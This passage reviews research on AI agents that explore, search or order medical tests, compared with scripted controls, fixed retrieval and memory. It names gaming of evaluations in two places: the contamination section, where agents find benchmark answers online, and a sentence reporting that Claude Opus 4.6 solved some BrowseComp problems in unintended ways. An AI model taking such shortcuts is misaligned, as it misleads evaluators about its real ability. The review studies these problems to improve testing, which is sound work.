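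The models scored lower when they explored for themselves because the script explored better than they did, not because exploring is harmful in itself. With images, the script needed about nine steps, fewer than any of the models, and missed nothing. Zhang and colleagues also ran this simple script in the text version, where it again took about nine steps. With that short record, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 86.7%, both higher than with their own longer explorations. The gap therefore measures the quality of the models' choices. A model that explored as well as the script should show no gap, and one that explored better could score higher with its own observations than with the script's.

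GPT-5.2 collected information quickly at first but often stopped before it had covered the home. It tended to head for each new door before it had fully explored the current room. Gemini 3 Pro usually scanned its surroundings before moving on, much as the script did, which may explain its smaller loss.

With text, GPT-5.2's gap grew from 14.5 points in two-room homes to 20.5 in four-room homes, while Gemini 3 Pro's shrank from 6.1 to 3.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with the number of rooms, but Gemini 3 Pro's text results don't fit that conclusion.

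### Beliefs that decay or resist correction

Better exploration would not have solved the models' problems with images, since GPT-5.2 scored only 57% even with the script's complete record. To find out what went wrong, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro write out a map of the home after each step. Both models answered about 95% of the questions correctly when given the true map, so their difficulty was in building the map.

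Part of the problem was perception. Each object could face one of four ways, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 correctly identified which way an object it had just seen was facing about 34% of the time.

GPT-5.2 also lost information that it had recorded correctly. It scored 72 out of 100 for the positions of newly seen objects but only 42 for positions on its final map. Some of that drop comes from objects it never found, which count against the final map. But Zhang and colleagues also checked whether its estimate of each known object's position stayed at least as accurate from one step to the next. GPT-5.2 passed this check only 56% of the time with images and 68% with text. It often replaced a good estimate with a worse one, although the object had not moved.

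The written maps probably understate what the models knew. Models scored slightly lower when they wrote their maps before answering, and Zhang and colleagues treat the maps as an imperfect record of the models' beliefs.

In a further test, the experimenters moved or turned four objects after the first exploration, and the models had to explore again and identify the changes. In the text version, the models found nearly all the changes. In the image version, GPT-5.2 scored 68 out of 100 at identifying moved objects and 14 for turned ones. Its new map still showed the old direction for 69% of the turned objects, compared with 5.5% in the text version.

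Zhang and colleagues call this belief inertia, meaning that an old belief persists despite evidence against it. For rotated objects, poor visual perception may explain much of it. A model that can barely detect which way a chair is facing has little reason to revise its belief after a second look. When the direction was given in text, the model usually revised its belief.

### Random walks, preset views and memory

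A scripted record is only one possible control, and the choice of control can change the result. In *Seeking in Space*, a November 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues used photographs from 72 real indoor spaces. A model started from one photograph and could make up to 40 moves, then answered several questions about distances and directions. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Model | Random walk | Own exploration | Ideal route |
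|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.1 | 74.0 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.8 | 68.7 | 89.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55.6 | 45.2 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.9 | 31.2 | 73.4 |
| SenseNova-SI-1.1-2B | 31.1 | 31.2 | 31.9 |

The strongest models chose their views well but could no longer see much of what they had found. A model that explored could see only its starting view and its eight most recent images, while the random walk and the ideal route supplied all their images at once. In that comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to choose its views little better than chance, and Claude Haiku 5.5 worse than chance. When Liu and colleagues limited the random walk to the same recent views, the strongest models beat it by 12 to 26 points.

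Better exploration can't help SenseNova-SI, a small model specially trained in spatial reasoning, because it gains nothing even from the right views. It scored about 31 regardless of who chose the views, and 35.9 with no images.

*VISTA* (He, 2026) describes software that keeps every past image in its original form and lets a model look at any of them again. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to act to make progress, the software raised Claude Opus 5's efficiency score from 40.68 to the maximum of 100. This suggests that memory can matter a great deal, but the software also lets the model see the games directly as images, which may account for part of the gain.

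Another common control is to give the model preset views, and models can do better when they choose their own. *VABench* (2026) tested four models on simulated robot tasks under two conditions. In one, the model controlled the camera, and in the other, it received five preset views whenever it needed to look. All four did worse with the preset views, which covered more of the scene but did not focus on the part that mattered for the next step. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 56% of the tasks when it controlled the camera. Each comparison used a single run, so small differences could be chance.

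Compared with the same preset views, active gathering can help some models and hurt others. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *3DHarnessBench*, had seven models write programs that rebuild a three-dimensional object. The models either received four views from evenly spaced angles or moved the camera themselves. Controlling the camera improved the likeness by up to 16% for the strongest models and worsened it by up to 17% for the weakest. Further tests showed that much of this difference came from how the models used the viewing tools, not from their grasp of three-dimensional shapes.

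Reports of such results therefore need to describe the control's views, including how good they are, how many there are, and whether the model can see them all when it answers. Replacing a thorough script with a random walk as the control could turn a loss into a gain for the same model.

### Reaching a given viewpoint

In the experiments above, the model explores to answer questions. *Where to Look* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) makes finding the right view the whole task. The agent receives a picture taken somewhere in a simulated home and has to move until its own view matches the picture exactly. It can step 25 centimetres in any of four directions, turn by 45°, tilt its head by 30°, or stop.

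Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without special training, succeeded in 12.0% of 500 tasks. Five people succeeded in 93% of a 100-task sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro took only about ten steps per task, and 87% of its decisions to stop came at the wrong viewpoint. In one version of the test, GPT-5 was at the right viewpoint every time it stopped, but it usually ran out of steps before stopping and succeeded in only 8.0% of tasks.

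Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, took about 34 actions per task but stood in only 3.5 different places on average. It walked back and forth between neighbouring spots or kept looking up and down. The agent succeeded 80.5% of the time when it started in the right place and only had to turn and tilt its head, but only 10.0% of the time when it faced the right way and only had to move.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model's main weakness is converting a difference between two pictures into a movement. The contrast probably exaggerates this, because turning and tilting allow only 24 views, far fewer than an agent can reach by walking around a room.

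The untrained open models scored 3.8 points higher on average with a short summary of their earlier actions than with all their earlier images. Training on the routes of a rule-based expert reversed this for Qwen3.5-9B, which then succeeded in 50.8% of tasks with its past images and 44.2% with the summary alone. The images contained useful information, but the model had to learn how to use it.

Other training methods gave mixed results. Reinforcement learning on complete attempts raised success from 50.8% to 51.4%, mainly in homes with several rooms. Rewarding the model for matching the expert's action at each step lowered success from 44.2% to 26.2% in a different trained version. Adding written explanations to the expert's routes lowered success from 50.8% to 35.6%. The test homes were new to the model but came from the same simulators as the training homes, so the gains may not carry over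 to real rooms.

### People who test, watch or propose

Scripts and random walks give a model different observations from those it would choose itself, so comparisons with them cannot show whether choosing has an effect beyond determining what the model sees. Zhang and colleagues introduce Theory of Space by citing psychological studies in which people who explored a space understood it better than people who received identical information. Testing for this effect in models requires a yoked comparison, in which a passive model receives the same observations that an active model chose.

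*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, June 2026) reports one such experiment with 306 adults. Participants saw a machine and four objects, two of which could switch the machine on. Either of these two was enough in the easier condition, but the harder condition required both at once. Participants had to identify the two objects and the rule.

The experimenters divided the participants into three equal groups. Testers put objects on the machine, saw what happened and decided when to stop. Each watcher saw one tester's complete series of tests and results. Each proposer suggested tests but saw the results of a tester's tests instead. The results in the harder condition, with 51 people in each group, were:

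| Group | Identified the right objects | Identified the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 69% | 82% |
| Watchers | 45% | 69% |
| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

Testers and watchers had the same observations, so the 24-point difference in the first column cannot be due to the information itself. With groups this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 43 points.

Yoking still leaves several explanations open. A tester can run the test that settles their own doubt and stop when satisfied, while a watcher who is still unsure when the record ends can't ask for another test. People who only watch may also pay less attention, especially in an online experiment like this one. Each of these differences would favour the testers, even if choosing a test didn't help a person understand its result.

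The proposers scored 12%, below the 17% they could expect from picking two objects at random. Samiei and colleagues infer that people need to see the results of the tests they think up. But the proposers also had to keep their own suggestions separate from the tests that had produced the results. Anyone who confused the two would have drawn false conclusions, which may partly explain the low score.

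### What the models' results can show

Samiei and colleagues also tested six language models, but only as testers. Each model had 24 attempts in each condition. These are the numbers of attempts in which a model identified both the objects and the rule:

| Model | Harder condition | Easier condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
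| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

In the harder condition, 34 of the 51 human testers (67%) got everything right, while GPT-5's success rate was 92%. In its successful attempts, GPT-5 used about as many tests as successful people did, 10.4 compared with 11.2.

Samiei and colleagues selected their six top human performers for having got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. This is the group they have in mind when they emphasise that even the strong models generally fell short of the top human performers.

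They also state that the models "do not consistently gain from choosing their own interventions". The published design cannot support this claim because it has no condition in which a model observes tests chosen by someone else. It measures how well each model does when choosing its own tests, but not whether the model would have done better or worse if it had been given the same results.

A watching condition for language models would be easy to run but hard to interpret, because a model's answer depends on the text in its prompt, regardless of who wrote it. If a second copy of the model received the first copy's entire record word for word, including its written reasoning, the two would give the same answers apart from random variation. The experimenter therefore has to change something for the comparison to be informative.

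Leaving out the written reasoning would show whether it helped the model interpret its results. Labelling the tests as someone else's would show whether the model treats its own choices as evidence, the error that Ortega and colleagues describe. Giving the record to a different model would show how useful one model's observations are to another. These experiments could give different results, though each might be reported as a yoked comparison.

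### Looking again at a single image

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026), by a different team from the one behind Theory of Space, tests whether models can keep returning to an image they already have. Its benchmark, ActiveVision, has 85 questions of 17 types. In one type, the model must give the order of labelled points along a tangled rope, and in another it must count the separate regions of grassland in an aerial photograph. A program drew each problem, so the exact answer is known, and an image generator then made the drawing look like a photograph. The shapes and positions are too irregular to capture in a short description, so a solver has to check the image repeatedly.

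Inspecting a supplied image again is different from acquiring new data. An ideal reasoner that had taken in every detail of an image would learn nothing from a second look, but it could still learn something by opening the door to another room. Real models miss details, so enlarging part of an image can help them. It can't reveal facts that the image doesn't contain, such as a flat battery in a car photographed with its bonnet closed. In ActiveVision, the image contains all the facts needed, so a wrong answer means that the model failed to extract or use them. In Theory of Space, a wrong answer can also mean that the model never saw the object in question.

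These are the shares of right answers:

| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 2.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, no tools | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 10.6% |
| Coding agent with Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.7% |
| Coding agent with GPT-5.5 | 37.6% |
| Coding agent with Claude Fable 5 | 50.6% |
| People (average of three) | 96.1% |

The high human scores suggest that the image generator rarely spoiled a problem. GPT-5.5 got 2.4% right when given only the question, and also 2.4% when given the image but using no reasoning. At maximum reasoning effort, it got 10.6% right at nearly a hundred times the cost.

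Without tools, the models missed a larger share of the items when an image contained more of them. When following a path, they usually went wrong in the first or second step. When comparing two panels, they missed most of the differences and often answered that there were none.

The coding agents could write programs to measure the image and inspect the results. They got between 43% and 66% of the comparison and matching questions right, since a program can often measure a shape and search for copies of it. They did much worse on questions that required following a path. The agent with GPT-5.5 solved 1 of these 25 questions, the agent with Claude Opus 4.8 solved 3, and the agent with Claude Fable 5 solved 10.

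The agents also failed to notice errors in their programs' output. In one hedge maze, an agent's program classified a shaded hedge as a path and drew a route straight through it. The agent looked at the drawing, judged that the route never crossed a hedge and gave the wrong answer. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per question on average, at a cost of about $3 to $8, while people took about half a minute.

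Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack robust active observation. Their results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a limit in how the models encode images. A model converts an image into an internal form once, and if that form is too coarse, the model could return to it many times and still miss the detail. A same-observations comparison could also help separate these explanations. If a model succeeded with enlarged sections chosen by a person, its weakness would be in deciding where to look.

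Stronger models have appeared since July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (November 2026) tested newer models on 161 tasks with scientific images, giving them tools to inspect the images and run code. Gemini 4 Carbon led, answering 103 tasks (64%) correctly in all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. The scores are not comparable with those from ActiveVision because the tasks differ, but Artificial Analysis likewise found that models often gave wrong answers after inspecting an image at length.

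## Benchmarks of searching against fixed retrieval and memory

Search agents usually answer hard factual questions more accurately than the same models do from memory, and they can find far more of the evidence than a single search does. The gain depends on how much the model already knows, how good its search engine is, and whether the test's answers are online. Searching can also make answers worse, particularly when the question has no answer or the documents don't contain the answer.

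### Search against memory

Many developers test search agents on BrowseComp, a 2025 set of 1,266 questions. Each question gives several obscure clues that make the answer hard to find, but the answer is short and easy to check. One question asks for a learning institution that held a three-day event in 2002.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compares recent models on BrowseComp with and without tools. A question counted as solved if any of a model's four attempts was right. With tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 20.4% to 69.8%, and MiniMax M2.5's rose from 44.5% to 73.0%. The two models scored similarly with tools, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered far fewer questions from memory and gained much more from searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, tools added only six to nine points for three of the models.

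*LiveBrowseComp* reduces the role of memory by using 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% from memory. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People solved about 30% of the questions in each set, so the new ones do not seem harder to research. The ranking of the models also changed. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp (68.0% to 51.4%) but lost on the new questions (33.9% to 37.6%). A high BrowseComp score therefore partly reflects what a model remembers.

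### Error rates with browsing on and off

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so some tests measure the share of claims that are false. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 in its system card, a developer's report on how it tested a model. Three sets of prompts asked for long answers about well-documented concepts, long answers about well-documented objects, and biographies. Without browsing, the reasoning version of GPT-5 had false-claim rates of 1.1% for concepts, 1.4% for objects and 3.7% for biographies, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With browsing, the rates were 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Browsing removed most of the errors in the biographies, but the other two sets had few to begin with.

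*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses more difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. It has 950 opening questions, and a second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge looks up the source and counts the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge instead counts replies that use invented packages or functions.

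These are the hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways, using 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects and 200 in programming:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
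| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average rate and reduced GPT-5.2's by almost a third. The rate rose slightly in two cases, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

Search was better at preventing invented references than at making claims match their sources. For research papers, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4%. Even with search, the cited source did not support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' inability to open PDF files from the search results.

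The hallucination rates without search overstate how often the models produced false claims. Without search, a model must also cite sources from memory, so a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. The judge is also imperfect. In a check of about 120 claims, it agreed with people 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

With search, GPT-5's error rate was about 1% on OpenAI's tests, while the lowest error rate on HalluHard was 30%. The tests used different models, grading and questions, and HalluHard's questions are deliberately about details that few web pages mention. An error rate "with browsing" therefore means little without a description of the questions.

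### BrowseComp-Plus

When an agent searches the live web, a tester can't easily tell whether a good result came from the model or the search engine, and the pages may change before anyone repeats the test. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. The team gave OpenAI's o3 the BrowseComp questions with their answers and had it find supporting pages. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking whether the pages contained everything needed, and 830 questions passed. To make the search harder, the team added pages that came up in web searches for parts of each question.

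Agents could search this collection with either of two engines. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a neural network to compare meanings. Each search returned the beginnings of five documents. The results for some of the models were:

| Model | Right answers, word matching | Right answers, meaning matching | Searches per question, meaning matching |
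|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |

The better search engine added 14 points to GPT-5's score and more than doubled the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Comparing two agents that use different search engines could therefore easily lead to wrong conclusions about their models.

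Chen and colleagues also tested the models with all the supporting documents in the prompt. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3%. When the models had to find the documents themselves, GPT-4.1 scored at least 58 points lower and Qwen3-32B at least 73 points lower. Qwen3-32B did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 when given the documents, but when it had to find them, it searched less than once per question on average, despite an instruction to use the search tool.

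The fixed collection also makes it possible to measure how much evidence a single search would find. With the whole question as the query, the top five results from the better engine contained 14.5% of the supporting documents, while GPT-5 found 79.0% over about 22 searches. Part of this difference comes from seeing more results, since 22 searches return up to 110. But even the top 100 results from the single query contained only 47.7%. With word matching, GPT-5 found 61.7% and the top 100 contained 4.7%. Choosing new queries based on earlier results therefore found documents that a longer list from one query would have missed. No model had to answer from those 100 results, so this compares only the documents found.

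### Finding evidence and using it

Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, kept GPT-5 and word matching but tuned the engine for long documents and gave the agent better tools. A search now fetched up to 1,000 results, which the agent could page through before choosing what to open. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 74.6%, slightly above the 73.0% that GPT-5 had reached with meaning matching and the original tools. The starting figure of 58.3% differs from the 55.9% reported by Chen and colleagues only because a different model graded the same answers.

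The same system with GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%. To show where agents lose evidence, Hsu and colleagues recorded which supporting documents the engine returned, which ones the agent saw extracts from, and which ones it opened or cited:

| Model | Returned by the engine | Extract seen by the agent | Opened or cited | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.7% | 73.6% | 58.9% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5 | 90.5% | 62.7% | 45.7% | 74.6% |
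| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 58.2% | 40.9% | 54.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's searches found as much of the evidence as GPT-5.5's did, but Haiku looked at less of that evidence and answered far fewer questions correctly, so a better search engine could hardly have helped it.

### Agents against fixed pipelines

On narrower tasks, a well-designed pipeline can match or beat an agent. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) compared a pipeline that always followed the same steps with an agent that controlled its own searches. Both used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching documents and giving them to a model with the question. The tests used questions about finance and general knowledge, posts from an English grammar forum, and factual claims to check against Wikipedia.

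Letting the agent decide how to reword queries worked slightly better than using a pipeline that reworded all of them. On a 100-point scale that rewards relevant documents near the top of the results, the agent averaged 55.6 and the pipeline 52.8. Most of that lead came from the general-knowledge questions. When the pipeline could also re-sort its results with a separate ranking model, it beat the agent by 49.5 to 43.9 on the finance and grammar sets. The agent could search again instead of re-sorting, but it did so only 10% of the time, and about half of the documents it got back were the same as before.

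The agent was also poor at deciding when to look up factual claims. It retrieved documents for only 49% of the claims that needed them, compared with the pipeline's 84%, and about 94% of its searches were for claims that needed one. These figures imply that the agent searched too little, although Ferrazzi and colleagues blame needless searching.

Results elsewhere favour agents more strongly. *AgenticRAG* (2026) tested an agent on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. The agent answered 92% correctly, compared with 94% when the model received the evidence directly, and used 7.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) as a single search. On BRIGHT, where relevant documents share few obvious features with the question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 49.6% of the relevant documents with its first choice, compared with 8.4% for a single search, and used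 2.6 times as many tokens. The evidence for agents is therefore clearest when the question gives little hint of what the right document looks like.

### When searching makes answers worse

Search agents are more likely than models without search to answer unanswerable questions. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions asked about the future, assumed something false, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", or were ambiguous, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

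With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer fell from about 54% to 48%. Most of this drop came from Hermes3-3B, a small model that fell from 61% to 28%. The other eight models fell by about 2.5 points on average, though one improved slightly.

Retrieved documents may lead models to answer unanswerable questions, because people write more about what they know than about what nobody knows. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for these questions suggested that there was no answer. The models declined to answer at least 89% of the time when all the relevant documents suggested this, but at most 20% of the time when none did. Some of this difference may be because searches for obviously unanswerable questions return such documents more often. When Xie and colleagues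 added such documents to the collection, correct refusals rose by only 3.6 points.

Adding examples of good refusals to the prompt helped more, raising correct refusals from 50.2% to 63.4% across six models while lowering accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. The tendency to answer rather than refuse after searching therefore depends partly on the prompt.

Searching can also lead a model to abandon a right answer. In another experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* removed every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and left only irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models that answered 26.1% of the questions from memory answered 6.2% after searching. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

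This result is only limited evidence against the agents. A search would normally find some support for a correct answer, so finding none is a good reason to doubt it, and the agents could not know that the experimenters had removed the support. The score also counts refusals as wrong answers, so some of the answers marked wrong may be cases where an agent sensibly declined to give an answer it could not confirm.

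The agents' behaviour with the normal collection is more worrying, because they searched more to check their own guesses than to follow up what they found. More than half of their queries contained key details that the model had come up with itself rather than taken from earlier results. When a search did return supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

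More searching does not always improve calibration either. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on BrowseComp-Plus with BM25 search. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its searches from about 2 to 19 per question and its accuracy from 9.5% to 28.7%. But the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 44 to 46 points, so its confidence apparently rose at least as much. The gap shrank for the smaller gpt-oss-20B. These runs can't show whether search itself makes models overconfident, because all of them allowed search.

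### Cost at similar accuracy

Systems with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in price. These are the costs of running all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, as reported by Hsu and colleagues:

| System | Right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, meaning matching, original tools | 73.0% | $361 |
| GPT-5.4, word matching, new tools | 73.3% | $176 |
| GPT-5, word matching, new tools | 74.6% | $95 |
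| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, word matching, new tools | 71.4% | $55 |

An agent that runs several searches at once can take fewer steps and save time without running fewer searches. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) presents an agent that scored 44.6% on BrowseComp in 60 steps, compared with 43.4% in 75 steps for Tongyi DeepResearch and 41.2% in 206 steps for MiroThinker. But the new agent makes 3.5 tool calls per step and the others make one, so it used about 211 tool calls, nearly three times as many as Tongyi DeepResearch.

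Xie and colleagues combine these costs in one measure, the tokens spent per correct response:

(tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) / correct responses

The sums cover all the questions, and a correct refusal counts as a correct response. Raising the reasoning effort of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from low to high increased the cost from 517 to 1,492, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a point and correct refusals fell by about one point. Allowing more than about seven searches brought no further improvement. Replacing Wikipedia with a poorer source, a collection of miscellaneous web pages, raised the cost per correct response for six models to 3.6 times as much, although their accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about one point.

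A system can save money by searching only when it needs to. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports answer times for Adaptive-RAG, which sorts questions by difficulty. Answering takes 0.35 seconds without retrieval, 3.08 with one retrieval and 27.18 with several. Adaptive-RAG sends 9%, 53% and 38% of questions down these routes, for an average of about 12 seconds, less than half the time of the slowest route. However, if a full language model decides whether to run a single keyword search, the decision costs more than the search.

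### Finding the test's answers online

Benchmark questions and answers often end up on public web pages, where an agent can find them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on six medical benchmarks with about 6,800 questions. It distinguished search results that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain a question's wording, and pages that contain both the question and its answer.

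The main agent tested, Tongyi DeepResearch, found pages containing the answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams. The figure was 8% for the medical part of MMLU, an older general test, and about 3% or less for the other four tests. On MedMCQA, 19% of the agent's provisional answers were right just before it found such a page, and 79% just after. The 19% is somewhat too low because the count treats a missing answer as wrong.

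Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. That figure comes from the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those for which no benchmark-related page came up. The comparison assumes the two groups were equally difficult. The agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points to its score. On MedMCQA and MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the agent did better on the questions without benchmark-related results, so the appearance of such pages is a poor measure of cheating. Without the MedMCQA questions whose answers the agent found, its score would fall from 87.3% to about 85%.

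An agent can find many of a benchmark's answers online without scoring much higher. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Restricting an agent to selected sources doesn't always stop it from finding the answers. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no MedQA answers, but it found the answers to 78% of the questions in PubMedQA, a test written from PubMed articles.

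In 2026, Anthropic slightly lowered Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score after finding that the model had solved some problems in unintended ways.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

A test of active gathering against memory or a fixed pipeline should meet these conditions:

1. Both sides use the same model with the same training. Otherwise, the benefit of training a model to search can pass for a benefit of searching.
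2. Both sides have the same budget of tokens, money or time, or the report states the difference. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) allows a rival system three times as many model calls as its own and says so, which makes its finding of lower cost more convincing.
3. Both sides use the same search engine and a saved copy of the same documents, and the same judge grades their answers.
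4. The testers run each question several times and report the spread. *MARO* (2026) points out that four well-known papers on multi-step retrieval report gains from single runs.
5. The testers block pages that contain the test's questions or answers, and publish every query and every page opened. They also report the score without search, which shows how much the model already knew.
6. Separate scores show how much of the evidence the agent found, how much of it the agent read, and how accurately the same model answers when it receives all of it.
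7. Some of the questions have no answer, and the report counts correct refusals separately from correct answers.

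## Simulated medical cases in which the AI must ask and order tests

Researchers have built simulations in which an AI system, like a doctor, has to question and examine a patient, order tests and decide when it knows enough to treat. It starts with little more than the patient's complaint and has to request everything else. AI agents have beaten doctors by wide margins in these simulations. But the doctors also had to gather their information, so these results don't show whether gathering information is better than reading a complete file.

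### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft preprint first released in June 2025, Nori, Daswani and colleagues built such a test from 304 consecutive teaching cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks these cases partly because they are hard. Each simulated case opens with two or three sentences. In one, a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina has a fever, failing lungs, cloudy patches on his lung scans, and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood.

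The AI system or human doctor can ask about the patient's history or examination, order a specific test, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model called the gatekeeper has the complete case file, including the diagnosis, but reveals only what a real doctor would learn from the same request. It does not interpret results, and it rejects vague requests, so "blood work" is not a valid order but a complete blood count is.

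Every test has a price, taken from a large US health system's 2023 price list. Each visit costs $300, which covers all questions and examination findings until the next test order. A second model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the published diagnosis. When physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with this model on five, and in four of those they thought its grading was too strict.

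### How MAI-DxO's panel works

MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, is software that has one language model play a panel of five doctors. In each round:

1. Dr. Hypothesis lists the three most likely diseases with a probability for each, and revises the list after every new finding.
2. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between those diseases.
3. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it.
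4. Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would be just as informative, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
5. Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.
6. The panel debates and then asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives its diagnosis.

In one version, a separate model call also estimates the price of each order, and the panel can cancel tests after seeing it.

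The panel weighs what a test would reveal against its price, much as a value-of-information calculation does. But it works entirely through prompts, so its probabilities are the model's own estimates. It stops when its confidence reaches a threshold, and the same kind of rule made GPT-4.1 stop too early in Dong and colleagues' animal game.

In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, fixed on the idea that antibiotics had poisoned the patient. It ordered a brain scan, an EEG and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

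With the panel, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the timing of the symptoms might mean the patient had been exposed to a poison inside the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols then found raised acetone, and the panel made the right diagnosis at a cost of $795. Nori and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the panel helps like this.

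### Separating the model from the panel

These were some of the results in the 2025 preprint:

| System | Right diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with the panel, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

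Most of the lead over the physicians came from the underlying model, o3, which was 59 percentage points ahead of them without the panel. The panel added 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, but it cut the cost of o3's tests by 40%.

Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. The average gain across all the models tested was 11 points, and only o3 and o4-mini had no significant gain. In the Battleship experiments, added components also greatly improved weaker models' scores but not GPT-5's. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, a physician's comment on a later version of MAI-DxO, likewise attributes most of the system's performance to the underlying models.

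The most accurate version ran several panels independently on each case and had another panel choose among their diagnoses. Its 85.5% accuracy therefore reflects more tests and reasoning as well as any skill in choosing tests.

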